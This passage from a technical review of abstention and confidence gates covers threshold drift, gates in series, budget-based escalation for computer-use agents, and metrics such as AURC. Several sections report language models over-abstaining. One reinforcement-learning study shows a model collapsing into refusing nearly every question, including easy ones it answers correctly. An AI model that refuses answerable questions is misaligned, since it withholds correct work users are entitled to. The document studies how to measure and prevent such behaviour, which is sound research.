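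Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, by contrast, always returns a threshold and its bound. They warn that the bound can be far above the target if the score ranks cases very badly, so an operator who copies the threshold without reading the bound may deploy a gate with no useful guarantee.

Coverage can be low even with a large sample if the model is rarely right. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, applied the same algorithm to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, the patterns of fragments that a laboratory instrument records. They had almost 9,000 calibration cases. When a prediction counted as right if the true molecule was among the top 20 candidates, the gate kept up to 87% of spectra at a target error rate of 50%. When only the top candidate counted, it could keep only a small subset. The best of their main models put the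 true molecule first only 13% of the time, so any gate with a valid guarantee had to withhold most answers. Grading more spectra would have helped little compared with improving the model or giving a chemist a list of 20 candidates to check.

### A fixed cut-off on a score that moves

These guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases and that the model and its score stay the same. The cut-off is a number on the score's scale, and that scale can change even if the answers don't.

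Suppose the running example has two classes and the gate acts on scores of 0.92 or above, so it acts on bands 1 and 2. The supplier then releases an updated model that gives the same answers, but its logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, are half as large.

| Band | Share right | Score before the update | Score after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.81 |
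| 3 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The gate now withholds all 1,000 cases, although the ranking is as good as before. Temperature scaling has the same effect if someone applies it after setting the threshold, so an engineer who improves an overconfident model's calibration can make the gate withhold every case. If the logits had doubled instead, band 3 would have scored 0.99, and the gate would have acted on 60% of cases with a selective risk above its 5% target.

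The operator can prevent this by recording which version of the model and score the threshold was set for, and setting it again whenever either changes. Changes in the inputs are harder to catch because they don't come with a version number. Sensor noise that lengthens every distance, as in the raw-input gates described earlier, has the same effect as an update that lowers every score.

### Fewer frames and unreadable scores

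In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested a fixed confidence cut-off while changing how many frames of each video the model saw. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. It saw up to 18 frames per video in the original condition and 6 in the other.

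| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without a confidence cut-off | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at a cut-off of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at a cut-off of 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

In the original condition, the gate cut the error rate by more than half. With fewer frames, it kept the error rate about the same but withheld another 10% of the questions. These figures imply that the gate withheld about 23% of the model's right answers in the original condition and about 32% with 6 frames.

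Removing two thirds of the frames lowered the average stated confidence from 0.832 to 0.804. Ortiz interprets this small drop as overconfidence, which assumes that confidence should fall in proportion to the number of frames. But accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points, close to the 3-point drop in confidence. The evidence against confidence from token probabilities is stronger, because it fell by 1 point while accuracy fell by 5 when the model saw frames only from the first half of each video. With 300 questions, all these differences are uncertain by several points.

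The study also shows how sensitive coverage can be to the cut-off. The model used only a few confidence values, such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Raising the cut-off from 0.71 to 0.83 barely changed coverage, but raising it to 0.92 reduced coverage from 63% to 17% and withheld 137 more answers, about 88% of which were right. If an update led the model to give 0.8 where it used to give 0.9, a cut-off of 0.83 would newly withhold answers to nearly half of all questions.

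Ortiz's gate also treats an answer as an abstention if its confidence is missing, if the model chose no option, or if the software can't read the output after one retry. This cautious rule had little effect in the original condition, where only 3 of the 300 outputs were unreadable. But if a new version of the model wrote "90%" where the software requires 0.9, the gate could withhold every answer, however good. Logging these cases separately from low-confidence answers lets someone diagnosing a live system tell whether a formatting fault or low confidence is the cause.

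### Gates in series

Software agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as opening a file, copying a figure and sending a form. If a gate checks every step, a task gets through only if every check lets it through. Suppose each check wrongly holds 2% of the steps it should allow, and the checks err independently. The share of 50-step tasks held at least once is then

$$1-0.98^{50}=0.64.$$

A gate that correctly allows 98% of acceptable steps interrupts almost two thirds of the 50-step tasks that should have run uninterrupted. The share is 18% for 10-step tasks and 87% for 100-step tasks. To interrupt only 5% of 50-step tasks, the gate could wrongly hold only about one acceptable step in a thousand.

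Real checks are rarely independent. If the same 2% of tasks set off every check, for instance because those tasks all involve an unfamiliar program, only 2% of tasks are held. An operator can't calculate the share of tasks held from the false hold rate for single steps alone, but can measure it by running complete tasks and counting how many would have been held at least once.

Rules that can only raise the level of review add to the problem. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a system for decisions such as insurance appeals that assigns each case to one of four levels. The decision takes effect at the lowest two levels, with occasional spot checks at the second, and waits for a person at the highest two. A final governing step can raise a case above the default level but never lower it, and the level then stays fixed for the life of the case.

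Such a rule prevents a later step from cancelling a review, which matters when someone is trying to manipulate the system. But it also preserves every false alarm. Suppose an operator used the rule at all 50 steps of a task, and each step had a 2% chance of raising the level by mistake. By the end, 64% of tasks would be under review unnecessarily. If each later step could lower the level and corrected 90% of existing mistakes, the share at the end would be about 2%.

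Seck's design avoids the worst of this because it normally sets the level once, near the end, and starts from the lowest level by default. It also ignores formatting errors that disappear on a retry. An operator who chose a higher default would lose much of that protection, because evidence could never lower the level for an easy case.

The test of the system used 11 appeals against an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. In the paper's table of results for each case, four decisions took effect subject to spot checks, and all four were right. The other seven waited for a person, and these included both of the system's errors and five of its nine right decisions. (Elsewhere the paper counts five spot-checked cases and only one error, which doesn't match the table.) Eleven cases chosen to be difficult can't establish how often the system would over-abstain in ordinary use, and reviewing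 some of the five right decisions may have been worthwhile. Seck acknowledges that sending every case to a person would also prevent unreviewed errors but would save reviewers no work.

### Setting the threshold by budget

An operator can avoid relying on the scale of the score by deciding what share of cases to escalate. The threshold is then a quantile, the score that separates that share of past cases from the rest. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer. A small, cheap model starts each task, and a gate decides whether to hand it to Claude Opus 5, a stronger and more expensive model from Anthropic.

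LEASH compares the small model's hidden states with those from the model's past successes and failures, and gives a higher uncertainty score to states closer to the failures. Unlike a distance computed on raw inputs, this distance takes into account whether past attempts succeeded.

One gate checks the task before it starts, and another checks every step of the tasks that remain. If the operator wants to escalate a share $p_{\text{esc}}$ of all tasks, and the initial gate escalates a share $p_q$, the step gate must escalate this share of the rest:

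$$p_a=\frac{p_{\text{esc}}-p_q}{1-p_q}.$$

If 40% of tasks are to be escalated in total and 10% at the start, the share of remaining tasks to escalate at the step gate, $p_a$, is 0.30/0.90, or one third. The operator sets the initial threshold so that 10% of past tasks score above it. For the step gate, LEASH takes the highest score that each remaining past task reached at any step, and sets the threshold so that one third of these maximums lie above it. Using the maximum deals with the problem of gates in series. A single step above the threshold is enough to hand over the task, so a threshold based on individual steps would usually escalate more tasks than planned.

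Wang and colleagues tested four small models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

| Small model | Success alone | Tasks escalated | Success with LEASH | Success with random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 45.4% | 67.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 64.1% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 43.1% | 66.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 51.1% | 69.9% | 63.3% |

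Opus 5 succeeded on 72.9% of the tasks when it handled all of them, at $0.51 per task. LEASH with Qwen3.5 did about as well for $0.41 and beat random escalation by about 12 percentage points. Roughly half of that lead seems to come from oversight rather than from choosing the right tasks to escalate. LEASH monitors the strong model after the handover and sometimes makes it reconsider, and without this step, success with Qwen3.5 was 67.9%.

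The step score was also weak, with AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.58 on the two models for which Wang and colleagues give results. It would not be sensible to read such a score as a probability of failure, but a quantile needs only the order of the scores. The guarantee is weaker as a result, because a budget limits how much the system escalates but does not guarantee any error rate on the rest.

A threshold taken from a quantile is still a fixed number, so the share of escalated cases will drift if an update changes the scale of the scores. Even in LEASH, the planned shares are only approximate, because the final score is refitted after the thresholds are set. The practical advantage is that an operator can recalculate the quantile from recent scores at any time, without labelled cases. In the example with halved logits, this would immediately restore 40% coverage.

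Recalculating the threshold every day also has a drawback, because the gate then escalates the same share of cases on easy and hard days. Suppose the running example has a budget of 40%, which is the best share on an ordinary day. On an easy day the five bands contain 400, 300, 200, 50 and 50 cases, and on a hard day they contain 50, 50, 200, 300 and 400.

| Day | Escalated by the cost rule | Total cost | Escalated by the budget | Total cost |
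|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 | 2,160 | 400 | 2,160 |
| Easy | 100 | 1,160 | 400 | 1,800 |
| Hard | 700 | 3,120 | 400 | 3,480 |

On the easy day, the budget sends 300 extra cases to reviewers, and the classifier had 275 of them right. On the hard day, the budget lets through 300 cases that should have gone to a reviewer, including 75 that the classifier got wrong.

Treating the budget as a maximum avoids the waste on easy days. The gate escalates a case only if the classifier's estimated chance of being right is below the cost-based threshold of 0.81. If there are more such cases than reviewers can handle, it escalates the least confident first. This again requires calibrated scores, so the operator has to keep grading a small random sample of recent cases, including some that the gate escalated.

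## Language models that decide for themselves when to abstain

A language model can withhold an answer without an external gate, because "I don't know" is one of the replies it can write. The operator then has no threshold to adjust. How often the model abstains depends on its training and the wording of the prompt, and either can make it decline to answer questions it would have answered correctly.

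### Scoring rules that make abstention worthwhile

Most benchmarks for language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore never scores worse than "I don't know", and developers who choose models by their scores will favour models that always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made the same argument in a *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

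The 2025 paper proposes a rule with three outcomes. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and an abstention scores 0. By Chow's rule, a model should then answer when its chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

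In the running example, the cost-based threshold of 0.81 corresponds to a penalty of about 4.26 points per wrong answer. A model that answers all 1,000 questions gets 838 right and 162 wrong, for a score of 147. A model that answers only bands 1 to 3 gets 568 right and 32 wrong, for a score of 432. The first model has much higher accuracy, but the second has the higher penalised score.

The paper also recommends stating the penalty in the prompt, as some school and university entrance exams do. Otherwise, a cautious model may be best under one penalty and a bold model under another. With the penalty stated, a single model could be best under every penalty if it adjusts its behaviour to match.

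### How the same rule can train a model to refuse

Several research groups have used this scoring rule as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce high-reward replies more often. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this training can leave a model refusing almost every question, including ones it can still answer.

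Their explanation starts with a single number $v$, which determines how likely the model is to answer. The probability is $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$, so it is 50% when $v$ is 0 and 0.7% when $v$ is −5. If the model would be right with probability $q$, an answer has an expected score of $m=q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$. The expected reward is $\sigma(v)\,m$, and its slope with respect to $v$ is

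$$\sigma'(v)\,m,\qquad\text{where}\quad \sigma'(v)=\sigma(v)\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr).$$

Training moves $v$ up or down in proportion to this slope.

Developers usually add a second force to keep the model close to the base model it started from. They subtract $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. For a choice between answering and abstaining, with $\pi=\sigma(v)$ now and $\pi_0=\sigma(v_0)$ in the base model, the divergence is

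$$\pi\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}+(1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi_0}.$$

Its slope with respect to $\pi$ is $v-v_0$, and the slope of $\pi$ with respect to $v$ is $\sigma'(v)$. The two forces together are therefore

$$\sigma'(v)\,\bigl[\,m-\beta(v-v_0)\,\bigr].$$

The term that rewards answering an easy question and the term that pulls the model back toward the base model both contain the factor $\sigma'(v)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so both terms shrink toward zero as the model approaches total refusal.

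The KL penalty for total refusal is also limited. If the base model answers 88% of the time, the divergence at total refusal is $\log(1/0.12)$, or 2.12. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues call typical, the penalty is only about 0.11 points per question. The reverse divergence, with the two models swapped, would rise without limit and prevent total refusal, but developers don't normally use it.

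If each question had its own $v$, this would do little damage. Training would settle at $v_0+m/\beta$, and with a small $\beta$ the model would answer when $m$ is positive and abstain when it is negative. The collapse that Che and colleagues analyse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because the average chance of being right is below the threshold.
- The questions share a readout, the part of the model that turns its internal signals into a decision, and the output of that readout has a limited range. Pushing hard questions toward refusal then pushes easy ones the same way.
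- Abstention is an action that the model can choose during training.

The running example narrowly misses the first condition at a penalty of 4.26, because the classifier is right on 83.8% of cases and the threshold is 81%. At a penalty of 9 it meets the condition, although the cases in bands 1 and 2 would still be worth answering.

For an example that meets all three, suppose the penalty is 4.5, so the threshold is 82%. Four fifths of the training questions are hard, and the model has a 25% chance of being right on each. The rest are easy, and its chance on each is 95%. Each answer to a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and each answer to an easy one gains 0.725. If one shared $v$ controls both, the average answer loses 2.355 points and training pushes $v$ down.

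A developer who watched only the average reward would think that training was going well. The reward starts at about −2.36, when the model answers everything, and climbs toward 0, when the model answers nothing. The best policy, which answers only the easy questions, would score 0.145. On a graph running from −2.36 to 0.145, the missing 0.145 would be about 6% of the height.

The climb also slows, which looks like ordinary convergence. Let $u$ be the average number of points lost per question and $t$ be training time. Once the model rarely answers, $\sigma(v)$ and $\sigma'(v)$ are both close to $e^v$, so $u$ is proportional to $e^v$ and $v$ falls at a rate of $u$. This gives $du/dt=-u^2$, so $u$ shrinks roughly as $1/t$.

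Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, can also change the penalty. It samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight replies abstain and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer's adjusted reward is $-\sqrt{7}$, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. If the eighth is right, its adjusted reward is $+\sqrt{7}$. In such groups the gain and the loss are the same size, so the effective penalty is 1, and training encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a nominal penalty of 4.5, that includes many questions on which the original rule favours abstaining.

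### What happened when they trained real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Their training set consisted of short factual questions, 80% of them hard for the model (a 15% to 35% chance of a correct answer) and 20% easy (at least 90%). The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that the model would answer. They used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out GRPO's distortion as the cause.

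They measured the effect on 500 easy questions kept out of training. The median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. But when they forced the model to answer each question 256 times, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so nearly every refusal on these questions withheld a right answer.

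A paired control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL charge and the random draws. The median probability on the easy questions stayed at 1.000, which is good evidence that the penalties on hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was almost zero, while the reward gradient in the control run was 108.

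The 7-billion-parameter version collapsed and later recovered. Its base model was already cautious, answering 51% of the questions it could answer when given the option to abstain, compared with 91% without that option. Training cut its median probability of answering almost to zero by step 10, and it stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 the median returned to 1.0, although the mean reached only 0.65. The theory allows for late recoveries because the easy questions keep raising the probability of answering, if only slightly. This recovery comes from a single run, however, and a developer who stopped at step 5,000 would have had a model that refused nearly everything.

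The work is a preprint, both models belong to one family, and the researchers chose the training mixture to meet the first condition. They didn't test free-text refusals or several features of commercial training systems. The experiment shows that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but it doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary development.

Two other projects, TruthRL (2025) and TIAR (2026), trained models with rewards for abstaining and reduced hallucination without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues argue that these results don't contradict their theory. Both projects used a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at only 50% and removes GRPO's distortion. Their training questions may also have been easy enough that answering everything didn't lose points. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by retraining those models with a harder mix of questions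 or a larger penalty.

### Keeping the decision out of training

Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question during training and report its confidence $c$. The operator then applies a threshold to $c$ after training. The reward is

$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The slope of the expected reward with respect to $c$ is $2(q-c)$, which pulls the report toward the true probability from either side. It contains no $\sigma'(v)$, because the model never chooses whether to answer.

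The first term keeps the model from gaining reward by answering hard questions wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence. Without it, a model with calibrated confidence has an expected reward of $1-q(1-q)$, which is 0.79 when $q$ is 0.3 but 1 when $q$ is 0. If $\alpha$ is above 1, a higher chance of being right always raises the expected reward. With $\alpha$ at 2, as in the experiments, the two expected rewards become 1.39 and 1.

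In three runs on the 1.5B model, coverage of the easy questions, which the model could nearly always answer, rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The gate still withheld answers to about a fifth of the easy questions, which the researchers attribute to the readout, a simple linear layer that estimated confidence from the model's hidden state before it answered. A single run on the 7B model reached a coverage of 0.98 with an accuracy of 0.94. The researchers did not test confidence stated in words.

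A system can also abstain while the model is still writing. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) assigns a reward of 1 to a right answer, 0 to a wrong answer and $r$ to an abstention. At every token, a small probe on the model's hidden states estimates the chance that the finished answer will be right, and the system stops the model when the estimate falls below $r$. The language model doesn't change, so this kind of abstention can't collapse during training.

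The estimate uses more information than one made from the question alone, which often gives little indication of where a long solution will go wrong. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Microsoft's Phi-3 solved 16% without abstaining. When each system withheld 90% of its answers, 64% of the remaining answers were right with this method, compared with 34% with the comparison methods. Qwen2.5 solved 43% without abstaining, and the corresponding figures were 91% with this method and 75% with the best alternative.

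These are large gains in selective accuracy, but at very low coverage. The base accuracies imply that the new method withheld about 60% of Phi-3's correct answers and 79% of Qwen2.5's at that setting. Whether that is too many depends on the reward an operator would give an abstention. Stopping early also loses any solution that would have recovered from a bad start.

### Teaching abstention by example

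A model can also learn from labelled examples when to abstain, without a reward. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes EvaluatorDPT, a classifier for business workflows that returns YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). It trains on TBD cases as well as YES and NO cases, so the TBD cases can influence how the model represents its inputs. An ordinary gate instead withholds the less confident answers of a model trained only on YES and NO cases. An operator can still add thresholds to EvaluatorDPT after training, and the outcome is TBD if no label reaches its threshold.

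A TBD label means that the evidence doesn't support either decision, and a model may assign it with high confidence. A low confidence score means that the model's answer may be wrong, even if the correct label is plainly YES. A trained TBD class therefore suits contradictory or incomplete evidence, but it won't necessarily catch the model's mistakes on clear cases.

On 44,597 test cases, EvaluatorDPT chose the correct label 82.6% of the time. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and mistaken uses of a label, was 0.80 for TBD, compared with 0.83 for YES and 0.85 for NO. The TBD score doesn't show whether the model deferred too often or too rarely. To measure over-abstention, an operator would count the cases the model marked TBD when the correct label was YES or NO. The paper comes from the company that built the model and includes no estimate of the consequences of a wrong deferral.

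For open-ended questions, developers can fine-tune a model to abstain where its confidence was low, as Asaria and colleagues did using average token probabilities to measure confidence. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried to make such a model adjustable through a threshold stated in the prompt. Moon estimated the chance that OLMo 3 7B, an open model, would answer each of 2,276 trivia questions correctly. The training examples showed the model answering if that chance was above the stated threshold and abstaining otherwise. Moon trained one version on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a later one on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

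| Threshold stated in the prompt | Coverage after training on two thresholds | Coverage after training on four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

The first version answered less often at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, though a lower threshold should lead to more answers. At 0.75, it withheld 94% to 95% of the right answers whose estimated chance of being right was above the threshold. One likely reason is that only 3.3% of its training examples at the 0.9 threshold contained an answer, so it mostly learned to abstain there. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, but the model still gave few answers at 0.75.

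In both versions, abstention also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words.", coverage at 0.75 rose to more than 90%. An operator could make this harmless-looking edit without realizing that it almost eliminates abstention.

The same two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, the model scored higher than a policy of always abstaining, though Moon did only one run. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) claims that its method, RLEC, lets a model adapt its decisions to a confidence target stated in the prompt. It notes that an earlier reinforcement-learning method failed to produce different behaviour for different targets.

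### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested models that had no special training. In their test, RiskEval, the prompt sets a score of one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and a penalty between 0.1 and 100 for a wrong answer. The questions all have known answers and come from GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions. A model over-abstains here if it withholds an answer even though its stated confidence is above the threshold that the penalty implies.

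The models made the opposite mistake and answered almost everything, even at penalties where only near-certainty would justify an answer. Their stated confidence hardly changed either. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, instead of leaving the decision to the model. The table gives average scores on HLE at penalties of 10 or more, scaled to account for penalty size.

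| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with an outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |

The outside threshold helped all ten models listed, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can estimate their own uncertainty but don't act on it. On HLE, that conclusion overstates how well the models estimate their uncertainty. Refusing every question would have scored 0, which is higher than any of the ten scored even with the threshold, so much of the gain may have come simply from answering fewer questions. The expected calibration errors were also very large, between 0.47 and 0.85.

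Two other studies found that a stated threshold does affect abstention, at least in some models. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 3 27B abstained more often as the threshold in its instructions rose. Without a stated threshold, it tended to abstain only when its calibrated confidence was below about 39%, far below the 77% at which GPT-4o switched. But GPT-4o was too cautious when the threshold was low. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although guessing at random among four options would be right 25% of the time. The *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues includes a test of four frontier models, which Moon also summarises. All four abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

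Moon's own tests on open models suggest that much of the disagreement comes from how the prompt presents the option to abstain. The tests used 500 answerable trivia questions and twelve versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. With the scoring rule alone and a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. The threshold had little effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point with the extra line, and actually lowered it by 5.5 points without the line.

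The extra line caused severe over-abstention at the 50% threshold. The models would have got about 47% of the questions right if forced to answer. With the line, they answered only 7%, which implies they withheld about 87% of their right answers. When an outside threshold on a calibrated score was used instead, the models answered 46% of the questions, with 71% accuracy, and withheld about 32% of their right answers.

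This comparison favours the outside threshold because Moon calibrated the score with labels from the test questions. When Moon calibrated the score on one trivia collection, TriviaQA, and used it on another, PopQA, it did worse at the 75% threshold than always abstaining.

Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain why the models ignored the threshold. Moon showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain under the scoring rule. The twelve versions averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (the choice ignores the threshold) to 1 (the choice follows it exactly). Some may have relied on their own estimate of whether the answer was correct instead of the stated probability. Two larger models scored much higher on this test, but raising the threshold still barely changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions.

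### Benchmarks with answerable and unanswerable questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scores models on 6,000 factual questions. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds (a penalty of 1). Since the questions test factual recall, abstention is useful only where the model doesn't know the answer. Under this scoring, a model over-abstains when it withholds an answer that is more than 50% likely to be right.

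When the benchmark launched in November 2025, before the current generation of models, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that refused all 6,000 questions would have scored 0 and ranked above every model except those three. A score near zero can come from extreme caution or from an even mix of right and wrong answers, and only the separate rates of right answers, errors and abstentions can distinguish the two.

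The ranking also depends on the penalty. In the running example, the index is 67.6 for answering everything and 53.6 for answering only bands 1 to 3, although the second policy is cheaper at the example's costs. Che and colleagues rescored published results under other penalties and found that a model with 16% accuracy could overtake one with 39%.

Other benchmarks include questions that no model should answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective interpretations or outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining, and fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often have an internal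 representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. One plausible cause is that training for reasoning usually rewards right answers but not abstention. Error penalties are meant to correct this incentive.

These findings concern too little abstention. A model that refused every question would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones, so detecting over-abstention requires comparing those results with refusals on answerable questions.

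*RefusalBench* (2025) measures how often models that answer from supplied documents refuse items they should answer (false refusals) and answer items they should refuse (missed refusals). Its short-answer version uses altered versions of 100 questions that all the frontier models in the study had answered correctly. Some of the altered versions call for a refusal. The model must either answer or give a code for its reason for refusing, and a refusal with the wrong code doesn't count as correct. In human checks, 93.1% of the short-answer items passed, as did 88.3% of the items in a second version with several documents per question.

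Starting from questions that every frontier model could answer makes false refusals easier to interpret, because they are less likely to reflect a lack of ability. But it leaves out the borderline questions where the threshold matters most, such as those a model has a 60% or 70% chance of answering correctly.

The refusal codes also make abstentions easy to count. In free text, a reply may hedge without clearly declining to answer. Moon compared a language model that classified the whole reply with a simple rule that searched the first sentence for an abstention phrase. For one reasoning model's replies, the language model counted 20% as abstentions and the rule counted 1%.

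## Measuring over-abstention

Grading every answer, including the forced answers on withheld cases, sorts the cases into four cells by whether the answer was right and whether the gate acted on it. The table compares the gate that acts on bands 1 to 3 of the running example with a gate that withholds every answer.

| | Acts on bands 1 to 3 | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Right, acted on | 568 | 0 |
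| Wrong, acted on | 32 | 0 |
| Right, withheld | 270 | 838 |
| Wrong, withheld | 130 | 162 |
| Coverage | 60% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 32/600 = 5.3% | 0/0, undefined |
| False-abstention rate | 270/838 = 32% | 100% |
| Share of errors caught | 130/162 = 80% | 100% |

The gate that refuses everything catches all 162 errors, so it looks perfect when tested on errors alone. Its selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, is undefined because it accepts none, and software that reports it as zero will rank this gate above every working one. *SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies the risk of restoring images for industrial inspection, avoids this by failing any certificate based on no accepted cases.

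A measure that combines all outcomes into one number must assign a value to abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* points out that overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate counts it as a right one. A model that refuses everything therefore gets the worst possible accuracy and the best possible hallucination rate. Accuracy among the accepted cases ignores abstentions. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) notes that two gates can both score 100% on this measure even if one withholds only errors and the other also withholds many right answers.

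The false-abstention rate is also easy to confuse with the "over-abstention rate" in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which is the share of all answerable questions on which the model abstains. If all 1,000 cases in the example are answerable, that rate is 40%, because it includes the 130 withheld answers that would have been wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) counts only abstentions on questions that the model gets right when it has to answer, so its measure is much closer to the 32%.

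Another measure, classification quality, is the share of all cases in which a gate acts on a right answer or withholds a wrong one. *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) uses it to compare gates that withhold different shares of cases. The gate that withholds everything scores only 16.2%. But the gate that acts on bands 1 to 3 scores 69.8%, below the 83.8% for having no gate, although it costs a third less at the costs used earlier. The measure counts withholding a right answer as equally bad as acting on a wrong one, so it favours acting whenever an answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

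### The area under the risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves from strictest to most lenient. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. In the running example, a score with no ranking ability would have an AURC of 16.2%.

| Coverage | Errors acted on | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all cases |
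|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 12 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 32 | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 82 | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 162 | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Average | | 7.2% | 5.8% |

In 2022, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommended AURC as the main measure for comparing confidence scores. Three of its four authors later helped write a critique of AURC, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). It argues that selective risk makes sense at one chosen threshold but not when averaged over thresholds, as it is in AURC. A very confident error counts at almost every coverage, and at low coverage the formula divides it by only a few cases.

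Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out how much each error counts. If a case scores higher than a share $G$ of all cases, an error on it has the weight

$$-\ln(1-G).$$

An error's weight in the AURC is 0 at the bottom of the ranking, 0.69 in the middle and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it grows without limit toward the top. Among 1,000 cases, an error on the top-ranked case adds as much to the AURC as about eleven errors in the middle.

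Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with the errors acted on as a share of all cases, in the last column of the table. They call the area under this curve the AUGRC. An error's weight is then simply $G$, so an error at the top counts about twice as much as one in the middle. The area also has a closed form. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

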